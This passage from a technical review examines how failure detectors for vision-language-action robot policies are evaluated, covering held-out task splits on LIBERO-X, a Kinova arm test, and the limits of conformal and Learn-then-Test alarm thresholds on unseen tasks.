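Three draws give only a loose estimate of average performance. The usual 95% interval for an average of three extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. With π0, SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks is 73.3 with a standard deviation of 11.9, so the interval runs from 44 to more than 100, which includes both random guessing (50) and a perfect score (100). With OpenVLA, the standard deviation is 5.4 and the interval is 60 to 87. The five Franka draws give a range of 57 to 71. These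 intervals are rough, because the formula assumes bell-shaped results and a ROC-AUC can't exceed 100.

Comparisons between detectors are more reliable than these intervals suggest, because all the detectors in a study are tested on the same draws of tasks, and a hard draw lowers every score. The right measure would be the standard deviation, across draws, of the difference between two detectors' scores, but the tables in *SAFE* give only each detector's own standard deviation.

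Testing more splits would take little time. The rollouts already exist, and Gu and colleagues' probes typically train in less than a minute, so training one on each of the 120 splits with fixed settings would take about two hours. Bhardwaj and colleagues used all 20 possible splits on VLABench. Podolinsky and colleagues held out each of the eight tasks on their physical robot in turn, with five random seeds per task.

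The same study shows how much of the spread comes from the choice of tasks. On LIBERO-10, where each seed holds out different tasks, VLA-TuG's early-detection area with π0.5 averages 47.9 on unseen tasks, with a standard deviation of 20.9. The standard deviation is 1.2 in one of the study's larger tests, where every seed holds out the same 43 tasks and only the shuffling of the training data and the probe's starting weights change.

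### Three degrees of newness on LIBERO-X

Podolinsky and colleagues also designed splits that control how new the held-out tasks are. They used LIBERO-X, a benchmark that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced to test how well VLAs handle conditions that differ from those in training. LIBERO-X has five levels of increasing change. Podolinsky and colleagues ran GR00T ten times on each of 218 tasks chosen from the lowest three levels.

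The paper describes each task by its skill, meaning the kind of movement it needs, such as pushing a button or stacking objects. It also gives each task a signature, which combines the skill with the type of object, the spatial relation, the landmark and the length of the task. Placing a bowl to the left of a drainer, for example, has a different signature from placing the same bowl on a shelf. The paper then holds out tasks in three ways.

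| Split | What is new | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | the individual task, though its skill and signature may occur in training | 175 | 43 |
| New combination | the signature, though its parts occur in training | 162 | 56 |
| New skill | the whole kind of movement | 159 to 209 | 9 to 59 |

The new-skill split holds out each of the eight skills in turn, so its numbers vary. Even the smallest of these test sets has nine tasks, three times as many as the usual LIBERO-10 test. But each task has only ten rollouts, compared with 50 on LIBERO-10.

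The next table gives the early-detection area, on which a useless score gets 20 or less. "Seen" means new rollouts of the training tasks.

| Detector | New task: seen | Unseen | New combination: seen | Unseen | New skill: seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.9 | 40.2 | 67.0 | 47.0 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 64.6 | 40.4 | 64.7 | 41.2 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 59.3 | 42.3 | 53.7 | 46.2 | 56.8 | 23.5 |
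| Mahalanobis distance | 69.6 | 30.6 | 64.4 | 22.3 | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| Nearest neighbors | 70.5 | 28.5 | 65.4 | 19.7 | 68.5 | 19.0 |
| Distance to cluster centers | 31.7 | 25.0 | 35.3 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 20.7 |
| STAC | 21.0 | 28.0 | 25.6 | 28.7 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| FailureSpot | 26.3 | 20.4 | 28.0 | 26.2 | 30.4 | 19.6 |
| ActProbe | 12.6 | 22.7 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 20.3 | 13.6 |

On new skills, only VLA-TuG and SAFE-LSTM score clearly above 20. VLA-TuG scores 19.0 points above that level, about two fifths of its 47.8-point margin on seen tasks. SAFE-LSTM scores 10.1 points above it, about a quarter of its 42.5-point margin on seen tasks. SAFE-MLP, which scores highest on new tasks, keeps about a tenth of its seen-task margin on new skills.

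The distance-based scores drop the most. On the new-skill split, the Mahalanobis score has the highest area of any detector on seen tasks, 71.2, and one of the lowest on unseen tasks, 15.9. When the training rollouts don't include a skill at all, their successes and failures all come from other kinds of movement, so whether a new attempt is closer to the successes or the failures has little to do with how well it is going.

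Detectors lose much of their performance even when the held-out tasks differ only mildly from the training tasks. VLA-TuG's score falls from 67.9 on seen tasks to 40.2 on new ones, although the detector trained on 175 other tasks that may share the new tasks' skills and signatures. Holding out an entire skill lowers the score by only about one more point. Part of the drop on new tasks may come from detectors learning which seen tasks usually fail, since the training set includes about six or seven of each seen task's ten rollouts.

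The three splits don't rank cleanly by difficulty either. Most detectors trained on failures, including VLA-TuG, lose less performance on new combinations than on new tasks, although new combinations should be the larger change. Each split uses a different set of test tasks, and some sets may be easier to judge.

STAC needs no training, and its area is 28.0 on the held-out tasks of the new-task split and 21.5 on those of the new-skill split, so the difference must come from the test tasks. If the new-skill tasks are also harder for the trained detectors, some of SAFE-LSTM's fall from 40.4 to 30.1 between the two splits comes from the tasks and not from the missing skill. STAC is close to chance on both splits, so it can give only a rough idea of how much.

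### How large VLA-TuG's advantage is

Podolinsky and colleagues report that VLA-TuG beats the strongest learned baseline by up to 30% on unseen tasks. This is a relative gain from the new-skill split, where VLA-TuG gets 39.0 and SAFE-LSTM gets 30.1, a difference of 8.9 points of area. A percentage of the raw score is hard to interpret because an uninformative score already gets about 20. Here it understates the gain, since VLA-TuG is 19.0 points above chance, nearly twice SAFE-LSTM's 10.1.

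Podolinsky and colleagues report VLA-TuG's gain over SAFE-LSTM as 14% on new combinations and −1% on new tasks. SAFE-MLP does better than SAFE-LSTM on both splits, so these figures make VLA-TuG look better than a comparison with SAFE-MLP would. Against the best other detector in each split, VLA-TuG trails by 2.1 points on new tasks and leads by 0.8 on new combinations and 8.9 on new skills. Its advantage still appears to grow as the tasks become less familiar, but only the lead on new skills is large enough to matter.

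That result comes from eight held-out skills, across which the standard deviation was 7.0 points for VLA-TuG and 8.5 for SAFE-LSTM. The 8.9-point gap between their averages is probably not due to chance alone, but its cause is less certain. Podolinsky and colleagues attribute the advantage to their pre-onset labeling. When they trained VLA-TuG with SAFE's labels instead, the area fell by 1.8 points on new tasks, 15.7 on new combinations and 17.4 on new skills.

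However, that relabeled version of VLA-TuG scored only 21.6 on new skills, whereas SAFE-LSTM scored 30.1 with the same kind of network and the same input features and labels. The two differ in details such as regularization, stopping rules and VLA-TuG's two extra outputs. These details evidently change the score by about 8.5 points, nearly as much as VLA-TuG's whole lead. Without the extra outputs, VLA-TuG scored 43.6 on new skills, 4.6 points more than the full version, though the results vary widely between skills.

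The number of runs also overstates the amount of evidence. Podolinsky and colleagues average their LIBERO-X results over 14 runs: three for new tasks, three for new combinations and eight for new skills. The three runs in each of the first two, milder splits test on the same tasks, so the 14 runs contain only ten distinct held-out sets. VLA-TuG's area of 47.0 on new combinations has a standard deviation of 0.6, which shows only that the result is stable for those 56 tasks, not how the detector would do on a different selection.

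Gemini labeled all of the onsets. Park and colleagues checked their own onset labels, made by GPT-5.2, by asking four researchers to rate them in 76 failed LIBERO-10 rollouts. The raters agreed with the model in 90.7% of the 304 ratings. This is encouraging for model-made labels in general, but the check covered a different model and an easier set of videos, with few wrong-object failures. Podolinsky and colleagues describe no comparable check.

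They also re-implemented every baseline, working from the published description of FailureSpot because it had no public code. The tuning was fair to the baselines, with 12 settings tried for each SAFE detector and 26 for the distance-based ones, while VLA-TuG kept a single architecture throughout. But Gu and colleagues designed SAFE's probes for features from the policy's last layer, and here the probes received VLA-TuG's features from an earlier one. The low figures for SAFE, FailureSpot and ActProbe may therefore be partly due to an unfamiliar setup. The LIBERO-X results also come from a single policy, GR00T. With that policy on LIBERO-10, SAFE-LSTM beat VLA-TuG on unseen tasks.

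### The same detectors on a physical robot

For the test on a Kinova arm, Podolinsky and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on 510 demonstrations of eight tasks and then recorded 399 rollouts. The tasks are more varied than those in the xArm test and include closing a drawer, flipping a basket upright, pushing a toy pineapple off a stove and stacking one block on another. Holding out one task often removes a kind of movement from the detector's training set, though the policy has trained on all eight.

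VLA-TuG has an average early-detection area of 25.8 on the held-out task and 47.6 on seen tasks. SAFE-LSTM scores 25.1 and 44.5. On the held-out task, SAFE-MLP scores 20.2, the Mahalanobis distance 19.6, the distance to cluster centers 19.4 and nearest neighbors 8.3. STAC, ActProbe and FailureSpot are missing because the researchers had not saved the action chunks that these methods need.

Neither leader is convincingly above the chance level of 20. Across the 40 runs, the standard deviation is 11.6 for VLA-TuG and 18.8 for SAFE-LSTM, and the runs cover only eight held-out tasks. If those tasks are treated as eight independent results, VLA-TuG's average has a margin of error of roughly ten points. Each task's result is also based on few rollouts. The policy succeeded 145 times, or about 18 times per task. Because the area covers false-alarm rates only up to 40%, each task's area depends on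 the seven or so successful rollouts with the highest scores.

The weak result is somewhat surprising, because 57% of the failures were missed or insecure grasps, which can happen in most of the eight tasks. Hide-and-Seek reached over 90% balanced accuracy on unseen xArm tasks, but the xArm tasks were much more alike, and balanced accuracy does not penalize late alarms. Computing the early-detection area for the xArm rollouts would show how much of the difference is due to late alarms.

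## How the alarm threshold is set and what its guarantee covers

The early-detection area summarizes a detector's performance over many thresholds, but a deployed robot uses only one. The user chooses the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, the target rate α, and a calibration procedure uses rollouts set aside for calibration to set a threshold for that rate. STAC, SAFE, ActProbe and FailureSpot all do this with conformal prediction, a family of methods that set a cutoff from ranked calibration scores.

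### A constant threshold from ranked scores

The simplest version is max-conformal calibration. Agia and colleagues used a rule of this kind for STAC, and Podolinsky and colleagues applied it to STAC, ActProbe and VLA-TuG. The calibration has three steps.

1. Run the detector on n successful calibration rollouts and note the highest score in each.
2. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
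3. Set the threshold to the k-th smallest of the n highest scores. If k is larger than n, set it to infinity, so that the detector never raises an alarm.

In the invented example of ten rollouts, the six successes had highest scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. For a target of 20%, k = ⌈7 × 0.8⌉ = 6, so the threshold is the sixth-lowest score, 0.60. For a target of 10%, k is 7, and six successes are too few to set a threshold.

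Suppose the robot now succeeds a seventh time. The guarantee assumes that the seven rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new rollout's highest score then has the same chance of being the smallest of the seven, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It exceeds the threshold only if it is the largest, which has a probability of 1/7, or 14%. In general, a false alarm requires the new score to rank above k among n + 1 values, and the probability of that is

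1 − k / (n + 1) ≤ α,

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Rounding k up makes the rate lower than α by less than 1/(n + 1).

The "+ 1" matters when there are few rollouts. With ten calibration successes and a target of 20%, the plain 80th percentile is the eighth-smallest score, which a new success exceeds with probability 3/11, or 27%. The corrected rule uses the ninth-smallest score, which lowers the probability to 2/11, or 18%. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) use the uncorrected percentile in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, a detector that tracks the objects in a scene, so they call their error rate approximate.

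The strong correlation between successive scores within a rollout does not invalidate the guarantee, because each rollout contributes a single number. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* that only whole rollouts need to be exchangeable.

The guarantee also doesn't depend on how good the score is. It holds even if the scores are random noise, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

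*SAFE* says that a score above the threshold lets the user declare a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α. But the guarantee covers only how often successful runs trigger alarms, so 1 − α is not the probability that an alarm is correct. That probability also depends on how often the policy fails.

### A threshold that changes during the rollout

A constant threshold works badly for scores that grow over time, such as SAFE-MLP's running sum. Suppose the sum rises by 0.1 per step in a normal 200-step rollout, and successful rollouts stay within 3 of that line. The line ends at 20, so a constant threshold must be 23 to avoid false alarms on successful rollouts. If a robot makes a mistake at step 20 and the sum then rises by 0.9 per step, it passes 23 only at step 44. A threshold set 3 above the normal line at each step would catch the failure at step 24.

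The functional conformal band is a threshold of this kind. Xu and colleagues used it for single-task policies, and Gu and colleagues adopted it for SAFE. It also works in three steps.

1. Take the score curves of some successful rollouts and compute, for every step t, their mean μ_t and a local width w_t, which is larger where the curves differ more.
2. For each of the other successful calibration rollouts, find its largest deviation from the mean, d = max_t (s_t − μ_t) / w_t.
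3. Let c be the k-th smallest of these deviations, with k as before and n now the number of rollouts in step 2. The threshold at step t is μ_t + c · w_t.

A new successful rollout crosses this threshold at some step exactly when its largest deviation exceeds c. The rank argument therefore applies to these largest deviations as it did to the highest scores, and the bound covers the whole rollout, not each step separately. For the bound to be exact, Steps 1 and 2 need different rollouts, because a rollout used to set the mean pulls the mean toward itself, which makes its deviation too small.

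STAC illustrates how a constant threshold on a growing score can delay alarms. Its score is also a running total, and in simulated tests by Xu and colleagues, its alarms came, on average, later than a successful rollout takes to finish. The threshold may not explain the whole delay, because the score itself may also react slowly.

### What a 20% target means for one calibration set

The bound of α applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over calibration sets. If many teams each collected their own set and computed their own threshold, their false-alarm rates would average at most α, but any one team's rate may be well above or below it. A set that happens to contain few high-scoring successes gives a threshold that is too low, which raises the false-alarm rate on later rollouts.

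Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the rate for a fixed calibration set. Take 79 calibration successes and a target of 20%. Then k is 64, and 15 of the 79 successes score above the threshold. The true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(16, 64) distribution, with mean 16/80 = 0.20 and standard deviation

√(16 × 64 / (80² × 81)) ≈ 0.044.

About two thirds of calibration sets therefore give a true rate between 16 and 24%, and only 52% give a rate at or below the target.

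Researchers can't observe the true rate, so they estimate it from test rollouts, which adds error. With 80 test successes, the standard deviation of this error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 80) ≈ 0.045. Combined with the earlier 0.044, this gives √(0.044² + 0.045²) ≈ 0.063, so a measured rate from about 8 to 33% is normal. Even when nothing has gone wrong, the measured rate is at or below 20% in only about 56% of runs.

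Podolinsky and colleagues use between 66 and 90 successful rollouts for calibration in each LIBERO-X run, and SAFE uses about 75 in its LIBERO-10 test with OpenVLA. On the physical Kinova arm, Podolinsky and colleagues have only 12 to 14. With 14, the standard deviation of the true false-alarm rate is 0.10, so a threshold meant to give 20% false alarms could easily give 5% or 40%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which keep the rate within about two points of a 10% target. Few robotics groups could collect that many successful rollouts on a physical robot.

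Reusing the same rollouts doesn't remove this spread. Ward and colleagues compute their threshold on 32 random halves of their held-out successes and average the results. The average depends less on how they divide the rollouts, but it is still unrepresentative if the held-out set is.

Podolinsky and colleagues found that, on new rollouts of seen LIBERO-X tasks, max-conformal calibration met its target in only 57 to 71% of 14 runs, depending on the target. They present this as a weakness of the method and warn of a false sense of safety. But for a target of 20%, the measured rate averaged 19.2% with a standard deviation of 7.2 points, and eight of the 14 runs met the target. These results are very close to what the calculation above predicts for a method that works correctly. The false sense of safety comes from assuming that a guarantee about the average also holds for each detector.

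A user can choose a higher threshold to make the false-alarm limit likely to hold for their own calibration set. With 79 successes, using the 69th-smallest score instead of the 64th keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below 20% for 94% of calibration sets. The average rate falls to 14%, but the detector misses more failures.

### Testing thresholds against two targets

Podolinsky and colleagues build this kind of high-probability guarantee into VLA-TuG and extend it to missed failures. The user sets a maximum false-alarm rate, α, and a minimum early-detection rate, β, which is the share of failures flagged by their onset. The method treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test, an approach taken from *Learn then Test* (2021), a paper on controlling the error rates of predictive models.

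1. List the candidates. Podolinsky and colleagues use 181.
2. For each candidate, count the calibration successes that trigger an alarm and the calibration failures with no alarm by the onset. For each count, compute the probability of a result at least this good if the true rate were exactly at the limit. The larger of the two probabilities is the candidate's p-value.
3. Move through the candidates from low to high, accepting each one whose p-value is small enough, and stop at the first that fails. Do this from 40 different starting points.
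4. Of the accepted thresholds, use the one that catches the most calibration failures in time. If there are none, abstain.

The lowest thresholds flag nearly every rollout, so a single pass from the bottom would stop at once. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore use 40 starting points. A pass can accept a threshold that misses a target only if the first such threshold it reaches passes the test by chance. They set the p-value limit at 0.0025, so the probability of this is at most 0.0025 per pass and at most 0.1 across all 40. With a probability of at least 90%, every accepted threshold meets both targets.

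To be this certain, the method requires calibration results much better than its targets. With 79 calibration successes and a false-alarm target of 20%, a threshold passes only if it flags at most six of them (8%), whereas max-conformal calibration would allow 15. For the method to certify an early-detection rate of 35%, a detector has to catch about 50 of 100 calibration failures in time.

On seen LIBERO-X tasks, the detector caught fewer failures in time under the stronger guarantee. With a false-alarm target of 20%, the highest early-detection target that Podolinsky and colleagues could certify in at least half of their 14 runs was 35%, which they certified in seven. In those seven runs, both targets held on new rollouts of the seen tasks. The measured false-alarm rate averaged 10.4%, about half the target, and the detector caught 58% of failures in time. With max-conformal thresholds,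 it caught 73% across all 14 runs. The seven certified runs are probably those in which the detector worked best, so the stronger guarantee may reduce detection by more than these 15 points.

Abstaining is useful because the user learns before deployment that the detector and the data can't support the request. It doesn't always mean the detector is poor. With a false-alarm target of 10%, a threshold may flag at most one of 79 calibration successes, and no run met that limit. On the Kinova arm, there are too few calibration successes for even a perfect detector to pass. If none of the 14 successes triggers an alarm, the p-value for a 20% target is still 0.8¹⁴ = 0.044, far above the 0.0025 cutoff. Passing would take at least 27 successes without an alarm.

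Because the method bounds both the true-positive rate and the false-alarm rate, it also gives a lower bound on the probability that an alarm is genuine, which conformal prediction on successes alone cannot give. The bound comes from Bayes' rule, with β in place of the true-positive rate and α in place of the false-alarm rate, and it depends on how often the policy fails. For α = 20% and β = 35%, Podolinsky and colleagues report a bound of 71% for GR00T, which fails on 58% of its LIBERO-X attempts. For a policy that fails on 10% of attempts, the same targets guarantee only a 16% probability that an alarm is genuine.

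### Why the guarantee stops at the seen tasks

All three methods assume that the new rollout is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. If the new rollout comes from a task that the calibration set doesn't include, its score is no longer equally likely to take any rank. In the invented example, the unfamiliar scene raised every score by 0.20, so two of the six successes would exceed the max-conformal threshold of 0.60. That is a false-alarm rate of 33%, compared with the 14% given by the rank argument. More calibration rollouts from the old tasks would only determine those tasks' false-alarm rate more precisely.

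The functional band can also fail because of timing. Suppose successful rollouts of the seen tasks score highest around step 50, when the robot grasps an object, so the band is high there. If the grasp in a new task comes at step 120, where the band is low, an ordinary grasp could set off a false alarm.

Calibrating on many seen tasks guarantees only an average false-alarm rate over those tasks. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that is always right about a group making up 90% of people and always wrong about the other 10%, which still meets a 90% guarantee. Similarly, suppose a detector is calibrated on five tasks with equal numbers of successes, and it never raises a false alarm on four of them but always raises one on the fifth. Its pooled false-alarm rate is 20%, but someone who uses the robot only for the fifth task gets a false alarm on every success. Since the guarantee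 doesn't hold for each task in the pool, it can't hold for a task outside it.

A guarantee for a new task would have to treat tasks, not rollouts, as the units of the rank argument. Suppose each of seven seen tasks has enough rollouts to find the threshold that would keep its own false-alarm rate at 20%, and the detector uses the highest of the seven. If a new task is exchangeable with these, it needs a still higher threshold with probability 1/8, so its false-alarm rate would stay within 20% with probability 87.5%. Hundreds of rollouts would count as only seven observations, and the highest threshold would probably miss many failures.

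Even this argument fails in the common LIBERO-10 test. The researchers pick the unseen tasks at random, so the ten tasks are exchangeable before training, but the detector then trains on the seven seen tasks and is calibrated on other rollouts of the same seven. Because it has learned what success looks like on those tasks, their successes tend to get lower scores than successes on an unseen task, and the threshold ends up too low for the unseen task. Calibrating on tasks the detector did not train on would remove this difference, but it would leave few of the ten tasks for training.

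*SAFE* calibrates the band on the same rollouts it uses to choose the detector's settings. For SAFE-MLP, the search tries from 12 combinations of settings on the Franka arm to 192 on SimplerEnv, and keeps the one with the best ROC-AUC. That combination probably came out ahead partly by chance, because the successes among these rollouts happened to get low scores. New successes would then score somewhat higher, so the false-alarm rate may exceed its target even on seen tasks. This effect is likely to be much smaller than the effect of a new task.

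Podolinsky and colleagues apply their guarantee only to new rollouts of seen tasks. Gu and colleagues write that the assumption behind the band may not hold on unseen tasks, but they keep the band as a principled way to choose a threshold. This is reasonable because a smaller α still gives a stricter detector. But on a new task, α no longer bounds the false-alarm rate, so the rate can only be found by measuring it.

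Conditions on a familiar task can also drift away from those in the calibration set. Ward and colleagues write that the guarantee may lapse during a long deployment because of hardware wear or changes in the environment, the operators' behavior or the sensors.

The direct remedy is to recalibrate with successes from the new setting, as Xu and colleagues did for one version of their physical-robot tests. A finite max-conformal threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 successes, or four for a target false-alarm rate of 20% and 19 for 5%. Four successes restore the average guarantee on the new task at the 20% target, but the true false-alarm rate varies between sets of four, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

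## Measured false-alarm rates against their targets on unseen tasks

Two studies of VLA failure detectors set alarm thresholds on seen tasks, then compared the measured false-alarm rate on unseen tasks with the target rate α. In both, the measured rate exceeded the target more often than it matched it. In the larger study, on LIBERO-X, successful rollouts triggered alarms 1.5 to 2 times as often on unseen tasks as on seen tasks.

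### The curves in *SAFE*

In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues computed the functional conformal band from successful rollouts of seen tasks and applied it to unseen tasks. For many values of α, the target false-alarm rate, they plotted the share of successful unseen-task rollouts that raised no alarm. A detector that meets its target follows the line 1 − α. The SAFE probes stayed close to that line with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and with the π0 reproduction on SimplerEnv. They fell below it with π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO-10 and with π0-FAST on the physical Franka arm, which means they raised more false alarms than the target allowed. No other score in the study stayed close to the line in all five settings either.

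These plots show the direction of the drift but don't reliably measure its size. Gu and colleagues publish no table of the values, and each curve comes from a single random split. The points on a curve also share the same calibration successes, so if those scored low, the threshold is too low at most values of α and the whole curve drops. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, there were about 84 calibration successes and 90 test successes, so at a 20% target the sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about six points. Three of the five curves fall on the wrong side of the line, which is weak evidence of upward drift. Choosing the detector's settings on the calibration rollouts may also have contributed to the drift.

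SAFE-MLP's thresholds missed their target false-alarm rates on π0's unseen tasks, even though it ranked rollouts about as well there as on seen tasks. They also missed their targets on the Franka arm, where the ranking got much worse on unseen tasks. The Franka false-alarm curve is the only one from a physical robot in either study.

Gu and colleagues defend the probes on the grounds that they catch more failures than the other methods do, and that a missed failure can be far worse than a false alarm. But in the three settings that drifted, some of the extra catches come from thresholds that were too low, which also raised the false-alarm rate.

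### Realized rates on LIBERO-X

Podolinsky and colleagues tabulated the measured false-alarm rates of their detector, VLA-TuG, for two ways of setting the threshold on the same scores. The table gives the mean and standard deviation (±) over their 14 LIBERO-X runs with GR00T.

| Target (%) | Max-conformal, seen | Max-conformal, unseen | Functional band, seen | Functional band, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
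| 10 | 9.3 | 15.6 ± 12.3 | 9.8 | 14.9 ± 9.4 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 25.8 ± 12.3 | 13.2 | 21.9 ± 11.9 |
| 20 | 19.2 | 37.2 ± 13.8 | 18.0 | 30.7 ± 11.1 |
| 25 | 25.1 | 48.7 ± 14.3 | 22.7 | 42.5 ± 12.1 |
| 30 | 28.6 | 56.9 ± 13.4 | 27.8 | 54.1 ± 15.3 |
| 40 | 37.6 | 69.8 ± 14.1 | 38.7 | 74.0 ± 15.0 |
| 50 | 46.1 | 79.2 ± 13.2 | 49.0 | 83.1 ± 12.6 |

On new rollouts of seen tasks, both methods' false-alarm rates were within four points of every target. On unseen tasks, both exceeded every target, and the gap widened as the target rose. With max-conformal thresholds, the gap was 6 points at a 10% target, 17 at 20%, 27 at 30% and 29 at 50%. With the functional band, it was smaller at targets up to 30% and larger at 40% and 50%.

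In the last row, with a 50% target, the max-conformal threshold is near the median of the calibration successes' highest scores, yet 79% of the successes on unseen tasks exceeded it. The probe therefore gives a typical success on an unseen task a higher peak score than a typical success on a seen task. With a 10% target, the threshold is high enough that only the highest-scoring successes on seen tasks reach it, and most successes on unseen tasks stay below it.

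Sampling error alone cannot explain why the measured false-alarm rate averaged 17 points above the 20% target over 14 runs. GR00T succeeds on 42% of its LIBERO-X attempts, so the unseen sets should contain about 40 to 250 successes. With sets of that size and a typical calibration set of 79 successes, a method working as designed would give a measured rate with a standard deviation of five to eight points in a single run, and its average over 14 runs should be within two or three points of the target.

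The false-alarm rate also varies more between runs than sampling alone would explain. Its standard deviation is 13.8 points, against five to eight from sampling, so the rate depends heavily on which tasks are held out. This matters most at the 10% target. Max-conformal thresholds met that target in seven of the 14 runs on unseen tasks, nearly the same share as on seen tasks, but for the mean to reach 15.6%, the other seven runs must have averaged at least 21%. Because the 14 runs contain only ten distinct sets of held-out tasks, the 15.6% mean is uncertain by about four points, so the 10% row is weak evidence of drift on average. At targets of 20% and above, the drift is around four or more times its uncertainty.

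Podolinsky and colleagues warn that these figures show trends, not precise rates. Their table pools the three kinds of split, and eight of the 14 runs remove a whole skill from training, so the drift could be smaller for a new task that uses a familiar skill. Separate rows for each kind would show whether it is. The runs also all use the same policy and simulator.

VLA-TuG caught a smaller share of failures on unseen tasks, even though it raised more false alarms there. At a 20% target with max-conformal thresholds, it flagged 73% of failures by their onset on seen tasks and 62% on unseen tasks, with nearly twice the false-alarm rate on the unseen ones. The gap is larger when the false-alarm rates are similar. At a rate of about 14% on seen tasks, it caught 65% of failures in time, and at about 16% on unseen tasks it caught 35%. A user who recalibrated on the new task to bring the false-alarm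 rate back to its target would therefore lose many of the timely catches, because recalibration moves the threshold but doesn't improve how well the detector ranks failures above successes.

### What Learn-then-Test gains by aiming lower

Learn-then-Test takes a false-alarm target and an early-detection target, and abstains if it can't certify both from the calibration rollouts. Podolinsky and colleagues paired each false-alarm target with the highest early-detection target that they could certify in at least half of the runs. The rates below are averages over the certified runs.

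| False-alarm target (%) | Early-detection target (%) | Certified runs | False-alarm rate, seen (%) | False-alarm rate, unseen (%) | Met false-alarm target, unseen | Met early-detection target, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0 of 14 | – | – | – | – |
| 15 | 15 | 7 of 14 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 35 | 7 of 14 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25 | 35 | 8 of 14 | 12.4 | 22.7 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
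| 30 | 45 | 7 of 14 | 15.2 | 24.5 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40 | 55 | 10 of 14 | 24.1 | 43.3 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50 | 65 | 10 of 14 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On seen tasks, Learn-then-Test met both targets in every certified run. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of certified runs, while max-conformal thresholds met the same targets in at most 21% of runs. Even if every abstention counts as failing to meet the target, Learn-then-Test met the false-alarm target in four to six of 14 runs, compared with none to three for max-conformal.

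Much of this advantage comes from Learn-then-Test's more cautious threshold. With a 20% target, its false-alarm rate on seen tasks is only about 10%, so a rise of half on unseen tasks still leaves it under 20%. A max-conformal threshold is set to match the target, with no such margin, so counting the runs that stay within the target favors Learn-then-Test.

A fairer comparison matches the two methods by their false-alarm rate on seen tasks. Learn-then-Test with a 20% target and max-conformal with a 10% target had false-alarm rates of 10.4% and 9.3% on seen tasks, then 15.5% and 15.6% on unseen ones, where they caught 37% and 35% of failures in time. Learn-then-Test at 30% and max-conformal at 15% were also close on unseen tasks, with false-alarm rates of 24.5% and 25.8%, and each caught 51% of failures in time. Both methods apply a constant threshold to the same scores, so when their thresholds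 are about equal, their false-alarm rates rise by about the same amount on unseen tasks. A user who halved the max-conformal target would get much the same detector on new tasks as Learn-then-Test gives at the original target. The match is inexact because the Learn-then-Test averages leave out the runs in which it abstained, which are probably the harder ones.

Learn-then-Test still has the advantage that it can abstain, whereas the max-conformal and functional methods returned a threshold every time.

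The paper's abstract claims more than the table supports. It states that under a shift to unseen tasks the bounds on missed detections and false alarms hold "in up to 86% of runs, versus at most 21% for baselines". The 21% is right for max-conformal thresholds at targets from 15 to 50%. But at a 10% target, max-conformal thresholds met the target in 50% of runs and the functional band did so in 36%. The functional band also met a 15% target in 29% of runs. The 86% counts only the false-alarm bound. Six of seven runs met that bound at a 15% target, but only five of the seven met the early-detection bound, so at most 71% met both. Across all targets, the share of runs that met both bounds is at most 75%.

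Podolinsky and colleagues also tested the bound that Learn-then-Test gives on the probability that an alarm is genuine. On unseen tasks, the bound held in every certified run for false-alarm targets from 15 to 30%, in eight of ten at 40%, and in seven of ten at 50%. The bound is weak at the 15% target because the detection target is also 15%, so the formula reduces to the policy's failure rate of 58%, which random alarms would match. The researchers attribute most of the runs where the bound did not hold to a difference between the policy's failure rates on the calibration tasks and the unseen ones. Using the failure rate on the unseen tasks made the bound hold in all ten runs at 40%, but in only six at 50%.

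### Studies that calibrate on the tasks they test

Conformal thresholds produce false-alarm rates close to their targets when calibration and test rollouts come from the same tasks. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors with four VLAs on the LIBERO simulator and on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens. It calibrated on 50 randomly drawn successful rollouts and measured false alarms on the remaining successes from the same pool. For a 10% target, the median false-alarm rate over 112 combinations of detector and setting was 9.7%, and half of the combinations fell between 9.5% and 10.0%.

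The rank argument gives almost exactly this figure. With 50 successes and a 10% target, the threshold is the 46th-smallest score, and a new success exceeds it with probability 5/51, or 9.8%. A single calibration set of 50 would typically give a true rate between about 6 and 14%, so the narrow range in the results probably comes from averaging over many draws. The comparison included SAFE, STAC and logpZO, none of which keeps reliably to its target on unseen tasks in the *SAFE* curves, so the scores themselves do not cause the drift.

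Rao and colleagues set a constant threshold on a running total that grows only while the score is above its usual level and never falls below zero. They avoided the functional band because it stays flat after the point where the longest successful calibration rollout ended, since it has no calibration data from successful rollouts beyond there. In their eight settings, 26 to 55% of failed rollouts ran past that point. The band could also raise more false alarms on a new task that takes longer than the calibration tasks, because successful rollouts would also run past that point. Nobody has measured how much of the drift in false-alarm rates on unseen tasks comes from this.

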